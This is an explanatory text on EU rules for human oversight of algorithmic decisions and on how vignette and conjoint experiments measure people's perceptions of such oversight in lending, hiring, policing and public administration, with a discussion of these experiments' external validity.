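# Validity of vignette experiments on human oversight of algorithmic decisions

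## Human oversight and how vignette experiments study it

Banks, employers and public agencies use algorithms to score people, sort their applications and sometimes decide their cases outright. Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can decide, check, change or reverse what the algorithm proposes. European law requires some form of it for many important decisions, and many researchers have studied whether people accept algorithmic decisions more readily when a human is involved. Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which respondents judge short invented cases whose details the researcher varies at random.

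### Forms of oversight in one loan decision

Suppose Maria asks a bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. The bank's algorithm compares her income, debts and repayment record with those of earlier customers, estimates a high risk of default and proposes a rejection. If the bank sends her the rejection immediately, nobody oversees the decision.

The bank could instead let a loan officer decide, with the algorithm's estimate as one item in Maria's file, or let the algorithm decide and have an officer check the result before the letter goes out. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, meaning a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. But an officer who decides has to form a judgement about Maria, while one who checks may only need to confirm that nothing is obviously wrong.

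With human review on appeal, a person looks at Maria's case only after the rejection has taken effect and she has contested it, so applicants who don't object get no human review.

Real arrangements fall between these types, and researchers have begun to study different degrees of human involvement. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared four regimes in predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees to places: full human discretion, machine predictions with high human involvement, machine predictions with low human involvement, and full automation. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined how the configuration of decision-makers affects perceptions of fairness among decision subjects, the people the decisions are about. Maria is a decision subject,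 the loan officer is a user of the algorithm, and a survey respondent who reads about Maria is an observer.

Acceptance means willingness to be subject to a decision procedure. Researchers can measure it with a rating, a stated choice or actual behaviour. It is distinct from perceived procedural fairness, which is how fair people judge the way a decision was made, apart from its result. Maria may find the bank's procedure unfair and still apply because she needs the money.

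### Why acceptance matters to law

People who think an official procedure is fair are more likely to see the authority behind it as legitimate and to comply with its decisions, so lawmakers have a practical reason to care how oversight looks to Maria. People's views also matter more directly in EU law, where a person's explicit consent can make a fully automated decision lawful.

The consent rule is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives Maria the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on contract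 or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In practice this is close to human review on appeal. If a loan officer really makes the decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, but the article does not define how much the officer must do.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output), and disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 14 does not expressly require an officer to look at every rejected loan. It requires separate human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people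 must verify a match, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Both of this section's standard cases, recruitment and credit scoring, count as high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists systems for recruiting or selecting people. *Essential Services Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the high-risk rules also cover credit scoring and creditworthiness checks, with an exception for fraud detection.

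These duties do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

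The GDPR may also change under a separate Commission proposal of 19 November 2025, which the European Parliament tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In spring 2026, the digital-rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among Member States had dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22.

### How a vignette experiment works

To test whether human review changes how people see Maria's rejection, a researcher first writes her case, including who she is, what she asked for, what the algorithm considered and what it decided. The researcher then creates versions that differ in only one passage. In one version, the algorithm rejects the application. In another, the algorithm rejects it and a loan officer checks the rejection before the bank sends it.

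Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, used a vignette about a job application. Alex applies for an engineering post on a job search website, and either "the algorithm" or "the manager" reviews thousands of applicants and selects the best for interview. Respondents in the algorithm group also read a definition stating that the algorithm decides without human intervention. Lee wrote the cases in the third person because earlier research suggested that this reduces the temptation to give socially desirable answers. The third person also makes respondents observers of Alex's situation.

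Each respondent could in principle give two ratings of Maria's case, Y(1) after reading the version with human review and Y(0) after reading the version without it. A respondent who reads a single version gives only one of these ratings. Because the versions are assigned at random, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their mean ratings is an unbiased estimate of the average of Y(1) − Y(0). If the mean rating is 4.4 in the group with review and 3.7 in the other group (invented figures), the estimated effect is 0.7 points.

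Lee asked respondents to rate how fair or unfair the decision was for the person in the case, on a scale from 1 ("very unfair") to 7 ("very fair"). *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) presented invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, and asked respondents how much they agreed with five statements, on a five-point scale. Preliminary tests revealed two problems. Respondents tended to read the statements about justice as indirectly asking whether they agreed with the decision, so the researchers put a separate question about agreement first. Respondents also struggled to answer questions about how the person had been treated, such as whether they had been able to express their views, partly because the cases were hypothetical. The researchers left those questions out, although a chance to be heard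 is one of the main things a human reviewer might add.

An experiment is between-subjects if each respondent sees only one version and within-subjects if each sees several. Binns and colleagues ran both kinds. In the between-subjects study, they divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw a single style of explanation for the computer's decisions, and the fifth saw no explanation. In the within-subjects study, 65 people read about an applicant whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving a different style of explanation. The style made a clear difference only in the within-subjects study, where respondents could compare several.

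A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each respondent serves as their own comparison, but it also lets respondents see what the researcher is varying. The between-subjects design is closer to Maria's situation, since she will usually encounter one procedure at one bank, while the within-subjects design is closer to that of a customer comparing lenders.

In a conjoint experiment, several features vary independently. A respondent might see two banks side by side. The first lets an officer check each rejection, answers within ten days and uses only income data. The second is fully automated, answers within an hour, uses spending data as well and allows an appeal to a human. The respondent chooses one bank or rates both, then sees a new pair. Because the computer draws each feature at random, the researcher can compare how often people choose banks with and without an officer's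 check, averaged over all the other features. This comparison shows how much oversight matters to respondents when it competes with speed or privacy, which a single rating of Maria's case cannot show. The result depends on which other features the researcher included and how often each appeared.

### Why researchers rely on invented cases

The method is cheap and gives the researcher close control. Lee recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each respondent one dollar for a survey that took about six minutes. Of the 321 people who responded, Lee kept 228, excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed, did not finish or did not qualify. They were spread across four cases with two versions each, an average of fewer than thirty readers per version.

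Researchers also use vignettes for ethical reasons, since a bank could harm applicants by randomly withholding human review to study their reactions. Vignettes can also describe systems that do not exist yet. Binns and colleagues conceded that invented scenarios may be less realistic than surveys of people with real experience, but they wanted to test styles of explanation that hardly any deployed system offered. Vignettes can likewise describe oversight under Article 14, which no bank has to provide before December 2027.

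Lee also cited earlier work suggesting that people behave in scenario experiments much as they do in life. Whether they do so in studies of human oversight has to be tested separately, and the early literature offered little evidence. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, searched four databases and the grey literature, screened 2,566 publications and kept 39 empirical studies. Most of the quantitative studies showed respondents an algorithmic process or its outcome, then asked how fair it seemed. Seven used a single question, sixteen adapted existing fairness scales and three inferred fairness from stated preferences. Fourteen of the 39 compared human with algorithmic decisions, and the review discusses only four that gave humans some part in an algorithmic decision. Ratings were common partly because the review selected studies of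 perceptions, but they were still most of the evidence available in 2021 on how people react to human oversight.

The literature has since grown, but the kind of research has changed little. The published version of the review, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), covers 58 studies, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) still draws on it for its account of automated decisions. The newest synthesis, *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026), is limited to personnel decisions and statistically pools 365 effect sizes from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. It found more negative reactions to algorithmic decision-making, with the size of the effect depending on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. The reactions measured were perceived justice, fairness,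 trust and trustworthiness, the attractiveness of the organisation, and the intention to pursue a job there. The intention to pursue a job is closer to behaviour than a fairness rating is, but it is still self-reported.

### Four ways in which a result may fail to carry over

Random assignment makes the comparison within the experiment valid, but it does not establish external validity, the degree to which the result holds for other people, versions of the treatment, outcomes and settings.

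The best-understood remedy is the one for differences between study participants and the people they stand in for. Online workers, for example, may react to human review differently from loan applicants. Researchers can reweight the sample to resemble the applicants if they have measured every characteristic that both differs between the two groups and changes the effect of review. If they have missed one, such as a past rejection by a bank, the corrected estimate may still be wrong.

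The treatment in Maria's case is a sentence about a loan officer, whereas in a bank it is an actual officer with a caseload, a time limit and a screen that already shows the algorithm's answer. The experiment measures the outcome as a rating on a scale, but the bank cares whether Maria applies, accepts, appeals or goes elsewhere. Reweighting the respondents does not fix either mismatch. The researcher has to make the description and the measure resemble their real counterparts before collecting data, or test several versions of each.

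Setting covers country, period, institutions and anything else that stayed constant during the experiment. Characteristics that vary within the data count as differences between people. A study with both British and Korean respondents can therefore adjust for the mix of the two. A study run only in Britain contains no information about Korea, so a forecast for Korea needs an assumption about why the effect would differ there. This matters here because 23 of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed took place in the United States alone.

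How much these gaps matter depends on what someone claims. In an invented example, Maria's case receives mean fairness ratings of 3.5 for full automation, 4.0 with review on appeal, 4.4 when an officer checks, and 4.9 when an officer decides. A bank then tries all four procedures and finds that 60, 66, 63 and 70 per cent of people, in the same order, complete an application. The sign of the effect generalises, because each form of oversight does better than full automation in both studies, but the ranking does not, because appeal and checking change places. The size of the effect can't be predicted from the ratings either, unless another study establishes how a difference of half a point on the fairness scale relates to a difference of six percentage points in completed applications.

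A legislator who asks only whether oversight makes people more willing to apply needs just the sign of the effect. A bank choosing between a check on every file and a right of appeal needs their ranking, and it needs the size of the effect to judge whether the officers' salaries are worth paying. Correct sizes for all four procedures would also give the ranking and the signs, but the sizes can't be inferred from the ranking or the signs. Even a correct ranking of the three forms of oversight doesn't show whether any of them does better than full automation.

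The most modest claim about an effect is its sign. Slough and Tyson (2025) formally analyze how evidence accumulates across studies in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*. Agreement in sign between two studies is weak evidence by itself, because two independent estimates would have the same sign about half the time even if human review had no effect.

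## What the scenario experiments report

Experiments on human oversight collect ratings, choices or both. In a rating study, respondents read about a way of making decisions and say how fair or acceptable they find it. In a choice study, they compare several arrangements and pick the one they would rather face. Of the five main experiments described here, four collected only ratings and the fifth collected both. The decisions in all five were imaginary, so no respondent gained or lost a loan, a job or a school place through an answer, even in the study that recruited actual job seekers.

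### Who makes the final decision

In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) gave invented cases to members of the German Internet Panel, a random sample of the population aged 16 to 75. The cases were set in banks, personnel departments, prisons and employment agencies, and each respondent read one from each setting. The researchers varied who decided, whether the program also used information about the person from the internet, and whether the decision helped or penalised the person. In the personnel cases, the employer was either hiring staff or dismissing them during their probation period.

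In the employment agency cases, the agency has developed a computer program for assigning support to job seekers. In the fully automated version, respondents read: "The program determines automatically whether the person is to receive a support measure." In the second version, the program recommends and an employee makes the final decision. In the third, the employee personally compares the job seeker's data with those of people who have already completed a measure successfully, and then decides. A program supplies information even in this third version, where the employee has the largest role, so the study can't show how people would rate an employee who works without one.

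After each case, respondents rated how the decision was made on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair". The 3,930 people who answered gave 15,525 ratings. On average, they found a human decision with an automated recommendation about as fair as a mainly human decision, and both fairer than full automation. They chose the two lower points of the scale more often than the two upper ones.

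Respondents also rated how acceptable each procedure was, and these ratings almost duplicated the fairness ratings (rank correlation 0.907). Kern and colleagues suggest that both questions may have measured a general sense that a system is all right, although they can't rule out that some respondents repeated their first answer.

In these German cases, the employee who received a recommendation always made the final decision, and respondents did not learn how carefully the employee used the recommendation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied this. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each person one of the four regimes, which that person read about in all three settings. In the policing case, a senior officer must decide whether to order body searches for weapons in part of a city.

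Under full human discretion, the officer studies earlier assaults, assesses the risk and decides. Under high human involvement, an algorithm also assesses the risk, but "the decision will never be based on the computer algorithm alone", because the officer always makes a separate analysis. Under low involvement, the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The officer makes a separate analysis only in some cases but can always depart from the algorithm. Under full automation, the algorithm orders the searches and the officer cannot override it.

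Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 ("very unfair") to 7 ("very fair") without learning the outcome of any case.

| Regime | All settings | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human discretion | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm with high human involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm with low human involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
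| Full automation | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

American respondents rated high human involvement highest and full automation lowest in every setting. Among the three regimes that use an algorithm, ratings rose as the human's role grew, but respondents rated a human working alone 0.31 points below a human working with an algorithm. The highest-rated and lowest-rated regimes were 0.56 points apart on a seven-point scale, and even full automation scored above the midpoint of 4.

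Respondents also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be, and high human involvement again scored highest, with a mean of 5.2. This explains part of its lead. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach held expected accuracy and personal characteristics constant, the advantage of high involvement over full human discretion shrank from 0.25 to 0.11 points. The disadvantage of full automation shrank only from 0.25 to 0.21 points. People seem to dislike full automation for some reason other than the mistakes they expect from it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random. Respondents estimated it themselves, directly after rating fairness, and a person who disliked a procedure may have rated it lower on both questions.

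Langenbach studied the subject again with a larger German sample. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people letters in which a public authority turned down a request. The requests came from an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a student who wanted to enter a master's programme in psychology. Half the respondents read letters with the sentence "This decision was made completely automatically and without human involvement." The other half read letters that ended "Yours sincerely, Meyer". No version combined a human with an algorithm, so the study compares fully automated decisions with human ones and cannot show what oversight adds to automation.

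When the letter gave no reason for the refusal, respondents rated the signed version at about 3.2 out of 7 and the automated version at about 2.7. Letters in other groups cited the applicable rules, stated the general rule, or added a reason specific to the applicant. This individual reason either named the cause of the refusal or described what would have led to a different answer. With either kind, the gap between signed and automated letters fell to about 0.2 points. Automated letters with an individual reason scored around 3.8, well above the 3.2 for signed letters with no reason.

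### When the human handles only doubtful cases

The experiment that found no benefit from human oversight described a weaker kind of oversight. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, who applies online for a loan and receives a rejection within a few hours. The researchers varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained its decision, whether a human oversaw the process, and whether Kim could appeal. Each respondent read one of the 24 resulting versions.

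Respondents in the group without oversight read that the bank's process "is now fully automated". The others read that it was "now hybrid" and combined artificial intelligence with human expertise. In the hybrid process, the system evaluates every application. If its confidence is high, it notifies the applicant without human involvement. If its confidence is low, "a human oversees the decision and makes the final verdict". The bank employee therefore has real authority, but only over low-confidence applications, and respondents never learned whether Kim's was one of them. Anyone who assumed that the system's confidence was high in Kim's case would have had no reason to rate the two versions differently.

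The main measure was the average of answers to seven questions about procedural fairness, including whether Kim could express a view, influence the result and have a mistake corrected. Human oversight made no detectable difference to this average (p = 0.95). A nonsignificant result alone does not show that an effect is absent, so Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis, which is moderate evidence for no effect. This evidence is stronger against a sizeable benefit than against a very small one.

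Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a very small benefit for a comparable arrangement. Their low-involvement regime scored 0.20 points higher than full automation, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance in the policing and refugee cases taken separately. The 0.20-point difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation, based on the value of 1.55 they assume in their own calculations. Yurrita and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects of about half a standard deviation. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a human who looks at some of the cases adds little, though not necessarily nothing, to perceived fairness.

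Having a human check more cases may not make decisions seem fairer either. Yurrita and colleagues report that Ruotong Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) described a human supervising every decision the algorithm made and found no evidence that this increased perceived fairness.

Respondents' comments suggest dissatisfaction with the kind of oversight. In answers to open questions, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. Thirteen said that a human should always make the final decision. One respondent who had read about the hybrid process wanted a person to review every application, "not just the ones which have low confidence". Oversight may also have drawbacks. In analyses not planned in advance, respondents rated the hybrid process slightly lower for consistency and freedom from bias, and oversight alone did not raise the rating on any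 of the seven questions.

### What people think of appeals

In the same experiment, letting Kim appeal clearly raised perceived procedural fairness. In one version, Kim "has no option to request a review". In another, Kim can object and supply further information, and the same system evaluates the application again, overseen by the same human if there was one. In the last, Kim can ask for a completely new decision by a human who was not involved before, based on the information already on file. Both kinds of appeal raised fairness ratings (p < 0.001), and the differences among the three versions accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

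The largest change by far was on the question about whether the decision could be corrected. Part of this result follows almost automatically from the questionnaire, because a respondent who has just read that Kim can appeal will naturally say yes. The question about having a voice in the process is more informative. On a scale from −3 to 3, the mean answer rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human. Even with an appeal, respondents still tended to say that Kim did not have a voice.

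It is less clear that respondents wanted a human to hear the appeal. The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in overall procedural fairness, even though one could be entirely automated. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reviewer, because Kim could add information when appealing to the same system but not when appealing to a new human. A respondent who valued both a new reviewer and a chance to explain would have found one of them in each version. The two differed only on the question about ethical standards, which Yurrita and colleagues take as a sign that people may expect a human at that stage on moral grounds.

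In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) examined the design of appeals by casting participants as rejected borrowers. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants each compared several review processes and rated the one that accepted new information as the fairest. When they had to trade one feature against another, they gave more weight to the type of review and the time it took than to who carried it out. In 2023 and 2025, Lyons and colleagues studied people's desire for control over such decisions. A desire for control would fit the earlier result, since applicants who can submit new evidence have some influence over what happens next, whoever reads it.

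Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several designs for appealing against decisions on Facebook, and Yurrita and colleagues report that none of them improved people's perceptions of fairness. The quotation in the 2020 study's title, *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, suggests that people probably saw little to gain from appealing because they expected the company to do as it pleased.

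### Choosing between two hiring systems

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems that varied at random on six features. For each pair, they answered "Which system would you prefer to be evaluated by?" and then rated how acceptable each system was.

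The first feature was the decision process, shown as "AI decides alone", "AI screens applicants first, human decides" or "AI suggests, human decides". The second was the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, which was about 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The other four were present or absent: a meaningful explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, human re-review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

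The standard way to summarise such choices is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a system when one of its features changes and nothing else does. For the change from "AI decides alone" to "AI suggests, human decides", the formula is

AMCE = E[ P(chosen | AI suggests, human decides; X) − P(chosen | AI decides alone; X) ]

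Here X stands for everything else on the screen, meaning the other five features of the same system and all six features of its rival. E means the difference is averaged over all the combinations of X that the computer could draw. Because the draw is random, a simple comparison of how often respondents chose each kind of system gives an unbiased estimate of this average difference. Respondents chose 60.4 per cent of the systems in which AI suggests and a human decides, and 32.0 per cent of those in which AI decides alone, a difference of 28.4 percentage points. The regression that Wang and colleagues used, which also accounts for the other features, gives 28.7 points.

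The figure of 32.0 per cent overstates how popular AI-only systems were. About a third of them were paired with another AI-only system, so respondents had to choose one. When the alternative had a human decider, respondents chose the AI-only system only about 23 per cent of the time.

The table gives the AMCE of each feature in percentage points. The last column shows how much each effect changed when wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval.

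| Feature added to the system | Effect on choice | Change in the effect as errors rise |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides, either version | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
| Human re-review after rejection | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.2) |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.2) |

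Having a human decider mattered most, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent, which raised the probability of choice by 28.5 points. Respondents cared much less about the difference between the two versions with a human decider. They preferred "AI suggests" to "AI screens applicants first" by only 3 points, although the human never sees applicants whom the AI screens out.

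An AMCE combines how many people care about a feature with how much they care, so it does not show what the majority prefers. Suppose that six people in ten slightly prefer an AI-only system and four strongly prefer a human decider. The six will often choose a system with a human decider if it has a lower error rate, while the four will almost always choose the human. The AMCE of a human decider can then be positive even though most people prefer an AI-only system. In the actual data, 77 per cent of respondents chose systems with a human decider more often than AI-only ones. This figure is rough because each person made only eight choices, but it suggests that the preference was widespread.

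Wang and colleagues also wanted to know why people value an appeal. If people see it as a way to correct errors, they should value it more when the system wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10 per cent. Another possibility is that people value a hearing for its own sake, as a sign of respect, in which case the higher error rate should not increase its value to them. An ordinary significance test cannot confirm this second prediction, because a study too small to detect a real increase would also find no significant one.

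An equivalence test addresses this problem by requiring the researcher to show that any change is small. Before examining the data, Wang and colleagues set the largest change they would call negligible at 5 percentage points in either direction. They tested two hypotheses, that the value of an appeal falls by 5 points or more and that it rises by 5 points or more. The change counts as negligible if they can reject both at the 5 per cent level, which is equivalent to the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lying between −5 and +5.

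The appeal passes the equivalence test because its interval, from −2.0 to 2.2, lies within the 5-point limit. If the estimate had been 1 point with an interval from −7 to 9 (invented figures), the change would also have been nonsignificant, but the appeal would have failed the test. The limit is a matter of judgement, and 5 points is generous, at about a third of the appeal's entire effect. However, the interval would also fit within a limit of 3 points, so the conclusion would be the same.

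The error-correction account predicts that the advantage of human involvement rises with the error rate. The results did not support this prediction, as the advantage was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10 per cent, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. The drop at 30 per cent is no longer significant under a different statistical model, so the data do not settle whether the value of a human decider stays constant or falls as errors become more common.

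These results agree with what Hermstrüwer and Langenbach inferred from their ratings, that the dislike of full automation is not mainly about mistakes. The hiring study provides better evidence on this point because the researchers assigned the error rate at random. It still doesn't show that people value an appeal as a sign of respect. Respondents may have doubted that re-review works in a system that makes many errors, or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a hint that the system made fewer errors than stated. They also didn't have to spend time on an appeal or wait for an answer, as real applicants do.

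Respondents also had to choose one of the two systems, even if they would have refused both. In separate questions at the end, they were more inclined to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (a mean of 3.24 out of 5) than to agree that such employers have the right to decide this way (2.85). The correlation between the two answers was 0.65, much weaker than the one between ratings of fairness and acceptability in Germany. Questions about what people intend to do therefore measure something at least partly distinct from what they approve of.

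### How a null result and a large effect can both be right

Adding a human overseer did not change participants' ratings of Kim's bank, but participants were 27 points more likely to choose a hiring system in which a human made the decision. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for this difference, and other experiments support both.

The first is that the two humans do different jobs. The bank employee handles only the files the system is unsure about, while in both human versions of the hiring system a person makes the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested the effect of the human's role by itself, changing the role while keeping the question the same. Compared with full automation, a human who usually relied on the algorithm raised the fairness rating by 0.20 points, and one who always made a separate analysis raised it by 0.56. No participant saw two regimes side by side, so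 ratings can reflect the human's role without a direct comparison if the role is large enough.

The second explanation is the format of the question. A respondent who reads about one bank has nothing to compare it with and may never think about who checks the files, but one who sees "AI decides alone" next to "AI suggests, human decides" can't easily miss the difference and has to act on it. Binns and colleagues likewise found that styles of explanation made a clear difference only when respondents saw several of them. Results on appeals were similar. Participants in the study by Lyons and colleagues compared several review processes and preferred one, while Kim's participants each saw a single process and rated the two kinds of appeal alike.

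Comparing two systems seems to matter more than having to choose between them. Respondents in the hiring study also rated how acceptable each system was, and the effects on these ratings had the same direction and nearly the same order as the effects on choices. But respondents could see both systems when they rated them. If Wang and colleagues had shown each person only one system, the effect of a human decider might well have been smaller.

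The two studies differ in other ways that could contribute. The loan study asked how fairly a bank had treated a stranger, while the hiring study asked which system the respondent would personally prefer to face. The setting could also matter, since people in Kern and colleagues' data minded full automation less in banking than in hiring. The hiring study was also far larger, with over 15,000 choices compared with 267 sets of ratings.

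The results therefore measure different things, and neither can be converted into the other. Yurrita and colleagues' null result is the better guide to what happens when a bank mentions a human check in the description of its only procedure. Wang and colleagues' estimate is more useful for predicting what job seekers would pick if they could compare employers' procedures feature by feature, with each feature equally prominent.

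### How setting and outcome change the picture

Kern and colleagues found that people objected most strongly to full automation in hiring and in decisions about early release from prison. In banking, respondents rated an automated recommendation with a human decision slightly fairer than a mainly human decision. In the other three settings, they leaned more towards the human. The researchers suspect that people want a human most when the stakes are high, but they didn't ask respondents how serious each decision was.

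Ratings also depend on who the human is. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing case, respondents rated an officer with full discretion at 4.51 and full automation at 4.50. In school admissions, where a board decides instead of one person, they rated the human regime 0.45 points higher than full automation. The researchers connect the officer's low rating with a loss of trust in the American police after the murder of George Floyd. If that is right, people judge human involvement partly by their opinion of the particular humans involved, and the same sentence about oversight could have a different effect in a country that trusts its police more.

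Some studies, however, have found that people consider algorithms fairer than humans for certain decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020), who found that students rated university admission by an algorithm as fairer than admission by a human committee. They also cite Nagtegaal (2021), who found that public employees considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify and algorithmic decisions fairer for simple ones.

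The evidence on outcomes is harder to reconcile. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments on decisions that favour or disadvantage the participant. Participants thought favourable decisions fairer than unfavourable ones, whether a human or an AI made them. When the decision went against them, they thought the AI fairer than the human because they saw the AI as unemotional. This advantage shrank when the researchers drew attention to bias in AI.

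Yet all the letters in Henning and Langenbach's study were refusals, and their respondents rated the automated ones as less fair. At least two differences between the studies could explain this. *For Me or Against Me?* deals with decisions about the participants themselves within organisations, whereas the German letters came from public authorities and concerned strangers. People who are turned down may find it less hurtful if no human judged them, while an onlooker may see only that nobody took the trouble to judge the case. This is a guess, because no study has varied both the outcome and the person affected in the same case. This gap is also a reason for caution about the other ratings, since respondents in the policing, school and refugee cases did not know the outcome, and Kim's readers knew only of a rejection.

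The purpose of a decision can also affect how fair people think it is to use these systems. Respondents in Kern and colleagues' study thought it fairer to use these systems for hiring than for dismissing people, and for granting support to the unemployed than for cutting their benefits. In banking, they considered offering exclusive products and restricting credit about equally fair uses.

### Five findings to be judged

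1. People prefer a human who decides with algorithmic advice to full automation.
2. Among procedures that use an algorithm, people rate those in which a human has more authority over the decision as fairer.
3. Nominal supervision, in which a human looks at only some cases or usually follows the algorithm, adds little to perceived fairness.
4. People want human review on appeal.
5. The setting and the outcome of the decision alter the size of all these effects and sometimes their direction.

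## Checking how the scenario describes human review

The job seekers who compared hiring systems saw descriptions such as "AI suggests, human decides". From this they could tell that the human has the final say, but not whether that person spends ten minutes or ten seconds on an application, or ever rejects a suggestion. This is the starting point for an objection to the scenario experiments:

1. Scenarios state that a human reviews or makes the decision, but include few details of how.
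2. Respondents fill in the missing details and picture a careful, competent and independent reviewer.
3. Real reviewers often lack these qualities.
4. The ratings therefore concern a procedure that may not exist.

The conclusion depends on all three preceding claims. A short description would do little harm if respondents pictured an overworked clerk. If real reviewers were careful, a favorable picture of them would be accurate.

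### What a short description leaves open

Suppose respondents read that a loan officer reviews every rejection before the bank sends it. Both of these invented officers fit the description.

| Detail | One officer | Another officer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve the loan herself | Must ask a manager to approve it |
| Information | Reads Maria's documents before seeing the algorithm's estimate | Sees only the estimate and the proposed rejection |
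| Time | 20 minutes per file | 40 seconds per file |
| Incentives | Answers equally for wrong rejections and bad loans | Must justify a reversal in writing, but not a confirmation |
| Overriding | Reverses 80 of 1,000 rejections | Reverses 3 of 1,000 rejections |

Researchers usually state the reviewer's authority. In the German employment agency cases, the employee makes the final decision, and in Kim's case, the bank employee has the final say on doubtful applications. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also told respondents whether the officer makes a separate analysis and how often the decision follows the algorithm alone. These descriptions include almost nothing about workload or incentives. By contrast, respondents who read a letter signed "Yours sincerely, Meyer" learned nothing about how Meyer had reached the decision.

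The claim that scenarios leave out how review works is therefore true of most details, but less true of authority.

### How the word "human" changes other assumptions

Even if a researcher changes only one thing in Maria's case, by adding a loan officer's check, a respondent may also conclude that the bank makes fewer mistakes because someone reviews the decision, that Maria waits longer for her answer, and that an officer who reads about her circumstances will be more lenient than a formula.

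Suppose, again with invented figures, that the check raises the mean fairness rating from 3.7 to 4.4. Respondents who read about the officer expect 10 per cent of rejections to be wrong instead of 20, and each percentage point is worth 0.03 points of fairness. The leniency they expect adds 0.2 points and the longer wait subtracts 0.1. If these influences simply add up, the effect of 0.7 points consists of

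0.7 = 0.3 (accuracy) + 0.2 (leniency) − 0.1 (delay) + 0.3 (human involvement as such)

The effect would be only 0.2 points among applicants who knew that the bank's officer takes time but corrects no mistakes and shows no leniency.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the general problem. Information equivalence is the condition that changing one detail of a scenario does not change what respondents assume about the rest. If Z is the version a respondent reads and B stands for that person's beliefs about the background of the case, the condition is

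B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent.

Random assignment makes the two groups of respondents similar, but the groups may still picture different banks when they read their versions of the scenario. If they do, the difference between their ratings may not measure the effect of the one belief the researcher wanted to study.

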